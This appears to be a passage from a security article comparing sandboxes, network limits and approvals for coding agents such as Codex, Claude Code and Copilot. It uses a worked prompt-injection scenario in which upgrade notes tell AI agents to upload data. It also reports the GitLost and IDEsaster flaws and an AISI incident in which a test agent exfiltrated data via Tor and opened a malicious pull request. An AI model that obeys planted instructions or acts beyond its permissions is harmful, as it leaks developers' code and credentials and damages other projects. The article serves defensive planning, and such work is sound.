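| Human merge approval | A person checks the code before it joins the project | Harm while the job is still running |

Narrow tokens need to limit what an agent can read as well as what it can change. In July 2026, SecurityWeek reported on a flaw called GitLost in a workflow built with GitHub Agentic Workflows. The agent responded to issues in public repositories but could also read the organisation's private repositories, so instructions hidden in an issue could expose private code. An agent with access only to the public repository would have had no private code to reveal.

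GitHub restricts the triggers for its own cloud agent, which responds only to people with write access and never receives comments from anyone else. GitHub also removes hidden text from issues before the agent reads them. A maintainer may still assign the agent an issue that contains a visible hostile instruction, or ask it to work on a project with a poisoned file.

Requiring approval before a merge doesn't prevent a token from leaking while the agent prepares the pull request. A pipeline may also run the proposed code, with access to secrets, before anyone decides whether to merge it. GitHub therefore blocks pipeline jobs on its agent's pull requests by default until a person with write access has reviewed the code and approved the jobs.

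An agent that only reviews code may not need permission to change anything. Codex has a read-only setting for pipelines, in which it never pauses to ask for more access. A separate job can post the agent's comments, so the agent doesn't need a token that can write to the project.

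## The same task compared across the three settings

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to update a dependency, an external package the project relies on. The agent reads the upgrade notes in the project's documentation, downloads the new version, runs the tests and returns the changed files. But an outsider has added an instruction to the notes for AI agents to send data to an external address.

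Many current models would ignore that line, but this comparison assumes that the model follows it and tries to send whatever it can read. The damage then depends on what the model can read and whether anything stops the upload.

Blocking every network connection would stop the leak but also prevent the agent from downloading the new version. The developer therefore has a reason to relax the network limits even for this routine task.

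### On a laptop, from the terminal

By default, Codex can edit the project without approval, in a sandbox that limits writing and blocks network access. It can still read local secrets unless the user adds a rule to prevent it. If the folder isn't under version control, OpenAI recommends starting in read-only mode instead.

The agent needs approval to download the package and again to contact the attacker's address. The developer expects a network request, so they may approve the second one without noticing that the address is different.

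Claude Code's defaults rely more on judging the agent's actions. Its sandbox is off, so a command can read the developer's other files and contact any site. In auto mode, a probe may flag the planted line and the automated reviewer may block the upload. If both miss the attack, no other default setting keeps the data on the laptop.

Codex users can relax the network limit without removing the rest of the sandbox. If they turn on network access without the network filter, the agent can send out anything it can read. With the filter on, commands can reach only the sites the user lists. The filter also blocks private network addresses by default, which protects a company's internal servers.

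For this task, the developer could allow connections only to the site that hosts the package. The update would work and the upload to the attacker's address would fail, but data could still leave if the package site accepts uploads.

Codex's full-access setting removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. It also switches web search from OpenAI's stored copies to live pages, which gives attackers another way to reach the model. Claude Code users who bypass permission prompts without turning on the sandbox are similarly exposed.

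### In a code editor

The Codex extension has the same default sandbox as the terminal version, so the upload again needs approval. With Copilot's default permissions in VS Code, the user also reviews the command unless a rule or an earlier approval allows it. Copilot's optional sandbox allows network access by default, so turning it on wouldn't stop this upload.

The editor may also send data out without an upload command. In the IDEsaster flaws, some editors contacted web addresses in files the agent had written. Updates have fixed some of these flaws.

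Some data may leak without an attack. OWASP advises developers not to open files containing passwords or private keys while an assistant is active, because the editor may send their contents to the model provider. Listing a file in .gitignore keeps it out of version control but, according to OWASP, doesn't stop an AI tool from reading it.

If the developer turns on automatic approval for everything, the agent has the same access as an unsandboxed terminal agent, plus the editor's automatic features. A development container would still limit which files the agent's commands can read, but the diff wouldn't show the upload.

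### In a hosted container

In Codex cloud, the system removes the project's secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent works offline by default. The upload therefore fails even if the model is fooled and nobody is watching. Being offline also prevents the agent from downloading the new version of the package. It can edit the version number, but it can't test the result unless the setup script has already installed the new version or the team allows access to the package site.

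Claude Code on the web allows access to package sites by default, so the update works. It can't connect to the attacker's own server, but it may be able to reach an account the attacker has on an allowed site.

Data can also leave through connectors, which are MCP servers that the user has enabled for the session. Anthropic says this traffic goes through its own servers and isn't subject to the session's network limits. An agent could therefore still post to a connected chat service even if the team has set network access to "None". Anthropic advises users to remove connectors that a session doesn't need.

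With full internet access, either product can send the attacker the project's code and any credentials stored where the agent can read them.

### The three settings side by side

The table shows default settings, except in the last row. "Copilot" means its harness in VS Code in the editor column and GitHub's cloud agent in the hosted column.

| | Laptop terminal | Code editor | Hosted container |
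|---|---|---|---|
| Files within reach | The project and other files the user hasn't blocked | Usually the same; fewer if commands run in a development container | A copy of the project |
| Credentials | Saved keys and logged-in tools, unless the user hides them | The same, plus any secrets in open files | Codex: no saved secrets, but ordinary variables remain. Claude Code: GitHub token stays outside, but variables are readable. Copilot: whatever the team provides |
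| Network | Codex: off. Claude Code: open, but the reviewer checks commands | Codex: off. Copilot: open to commands that run | Codex: off. Claude Code and Copilot: listed sites |
| Lasting changes | Codex: project and temporary folders. Claude Code: whatever the reviewer allows | The same limits for Codex; some editors may also act on changed settings | Codex: a diff. Claude Code and Copilot: a branch on GitHub |
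| Who approves | Codex: the user, for access beyond the sandbox. Claude Code: mostly the automated reviewer | Codex and Copilot: the user, unless a rule or saved approval applies | Usually nobody during the task; a person reviews the result |
| Logs | Codex: exported logs are off. Claude Code: local session transcripts | Codex: the same. VS Code: a list of edited files that may miss changes made by commands | Codex: commands the agent ran. Claude Code: hostnames it requested. Copilot: blocked requests |
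| Who holds the code | The developer; the model provider receives what the agent reads | The same, plus code sent for autocomplete | The hosting provider also has a copy of the project |
| If the user removes prompts and network limits | Most of what the developer can read can go anywhere | The same, with the editor's automatic features as well | The project and any readable secrets can go anywhere |

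### When the cloud agent is more exposed

Suppose a team wants its cloud agent to check the new package on a live service. The team turns on full internet access and saves a deployment key as an ordinary environment variable. The planted line can now make the agent send out both the code and the key. Deleting the container afterwards wouldn't stop the attacker from using the key on another computer to change the live service.

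Suppose a developer runs the same task on a laptop, in a virtual machine that contains only the project. The network filter allows connections only to the package site and the model provider, and the deployment key stays outside the virtual machine. An agent that follows the planted line can't contact the attacker's server, and it can read only the project, even though the laptop may hold many more secrets than the cloud container.

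An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how open internet access can add risk. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had opened a malicious pull request on a real open-source project, and they stopped all related evaluations. According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, the institute had not restricted its agents' access to the open internet.

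The institute had turned off the model's misuse filters to test what it could do, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would behave this way. But the agent still reached other people's software even though it was running on a remote machine as part of a test.

### What the guidance recommends

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three controls that the company's AI red team, which tests systems by attacking them, considers mandatory:

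- block network connections except to known destinations;
- block writing outside the project folder;
- block the agent from changing configuration files anywhere, including inside the project.

Codex's local defaults come close to meeting these. They block network access and protect several settings folders, but not an AGENTS.md file in the main project folder. NVIDIA wants instruction files protected too, since an attacker could use them to influence later sessions. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so the operating system enforces none of the three.

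NVIDIA also recommends putting the whole editor in the sandbox, along with everything it starts, which would limit the damage from its automatic features.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the agency wants agents always to run in a sandbox, with the network closed by default where possible. It ranks network restrictions on a four-level scale, which starts at unrestricted access and ends with a locally hosted model and no outside network. A similar scale for isolation ends with dedicated hardware.

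These scales are more useful for choosing a setup than the labels "local" and "cloud". An agent with unrestricted access is at the bottom of the network scale whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud. A laptop agent that depends on a provider's model can't reach the top, however strict its sandbox is.

The NCSC also recommends being able to halt an agent immediately, including by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. A team using a cloud agent needs to know in advance how to do this, because closing the laptop may not stop the session. The agency suggests running early experiments during office hours, when people are available to intervene.

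Official advice is more cautious about which tasks to give an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and giving them no write access to logs. On a laptop, an agent with the user's permissions may be able to change logs stored locally, which is a reason to send them to another system.

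For the package update itself, OWASP recommends following the team's normal process for updating dependencies instead of relying on an AI's suggestions, and checking each new version for known flaws. It also suggests blocking packages below a minimum age, which gives others time to discover a malicious release. These checks are useful in every setting, because a sandbox that allows access to the package site will also allow a malicious package from it.

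### Where the advice differs

All of this guidance supports limiting network access and giving agents only the credentials they need. The sources disagree more about how strong the boundary should be and when a person should approve an action.

OWASP accepts development containers, virtual machines or temporary cloud workspaces. NVIDIA prefers full virtualisation because a container shares its host's kernel. For classified, regulated or highly sensitive code, OWASP recommends a self-hosted tool or one with no outside connection, which would rule out the standard cloud products compared here.

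OWASP also recommends limiting which commands an agent can run. NVIDIA says operating-system controls should make such limits redundant, although they may help if the sandbox is misconfigured. The evidence mostly supports NVIDIA, since most lists of forbidden commands proved fragile in the test in Rashidi's review.

The six agencies include network connections among the actions that may need human approval because a mistake could have serious consequences. NVIDIA recommends letting an agent contact approved sites without asking, but requiring new approval for each exception. It warns that a later attack could exploit a saved approval. Codex and Claude Code both let users save approvals, so a team that follows this advice has to avoid that convenience.

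NVIDIA acknowledges that asking every time can also make people less careful. For the package update, it would be safer to allow the package site in advance and block other destinations than to ask the developer about each connection.

OWASP and NVIDIA also disagree about configuration files. OWASP would let an agent change its own instruction file if the developer explicitly approves. NVIDIA wants the user to make such changes by hand, with no option to approve them through the editor. NVIDIA's rule is stricter than VS Code's approval prompt for sensitive files, but it would also prevent a developer from approving a harmful change by mistake.

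The advice on sensitive work isn't entirely consistent either. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) recommends more review, testing and approval for higher-risk code, such as login systems and critical infrastructure. This allows more use of AI tools than the rule the agency co-wrote five months earlier, that agents should do only low-risk tasks. But the later advice covers AI-assisted programming more broadly, and a person may review generated code before it has any effect.

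*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that US agencies published voluntary guidance in October on sandboxes for testing AI models. The guidance is aimed at companies developing frontier models, so it is less directly useful to a team choosing a coding assistant.

### Which recommendations have measurements behind them

NVIDIA bases its controls on its red team's experience and gives no success rates. OWASP and the six agencies also don't measure how much harm their recommendations prevent. The agencies say that current security evaluations only partly reflect real use and that small changes in wording can change the results. The NCSC has run its own experiments with agents but calls its advice interim and expects good practice to change.

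Other research supports some of the recommendations. Gray Swan's tailored attacks show why a team shouldn't rely on the model's own safeguards. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers supports reducing routine permission prompts, and the permission tests by Yang, Zhou and colleagues support stating what the agent may change. None of these tests involved developers working on their own projects.

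The case for blocking network access and removing credentials depends less on measurement, because an agent can't send a key it has never had access to or use a connection that the system blocks. These limits work only if the sandbox enforces them, so a team can learn more from testing its own configuration with fake secrets than from the label "local" or "cloud".
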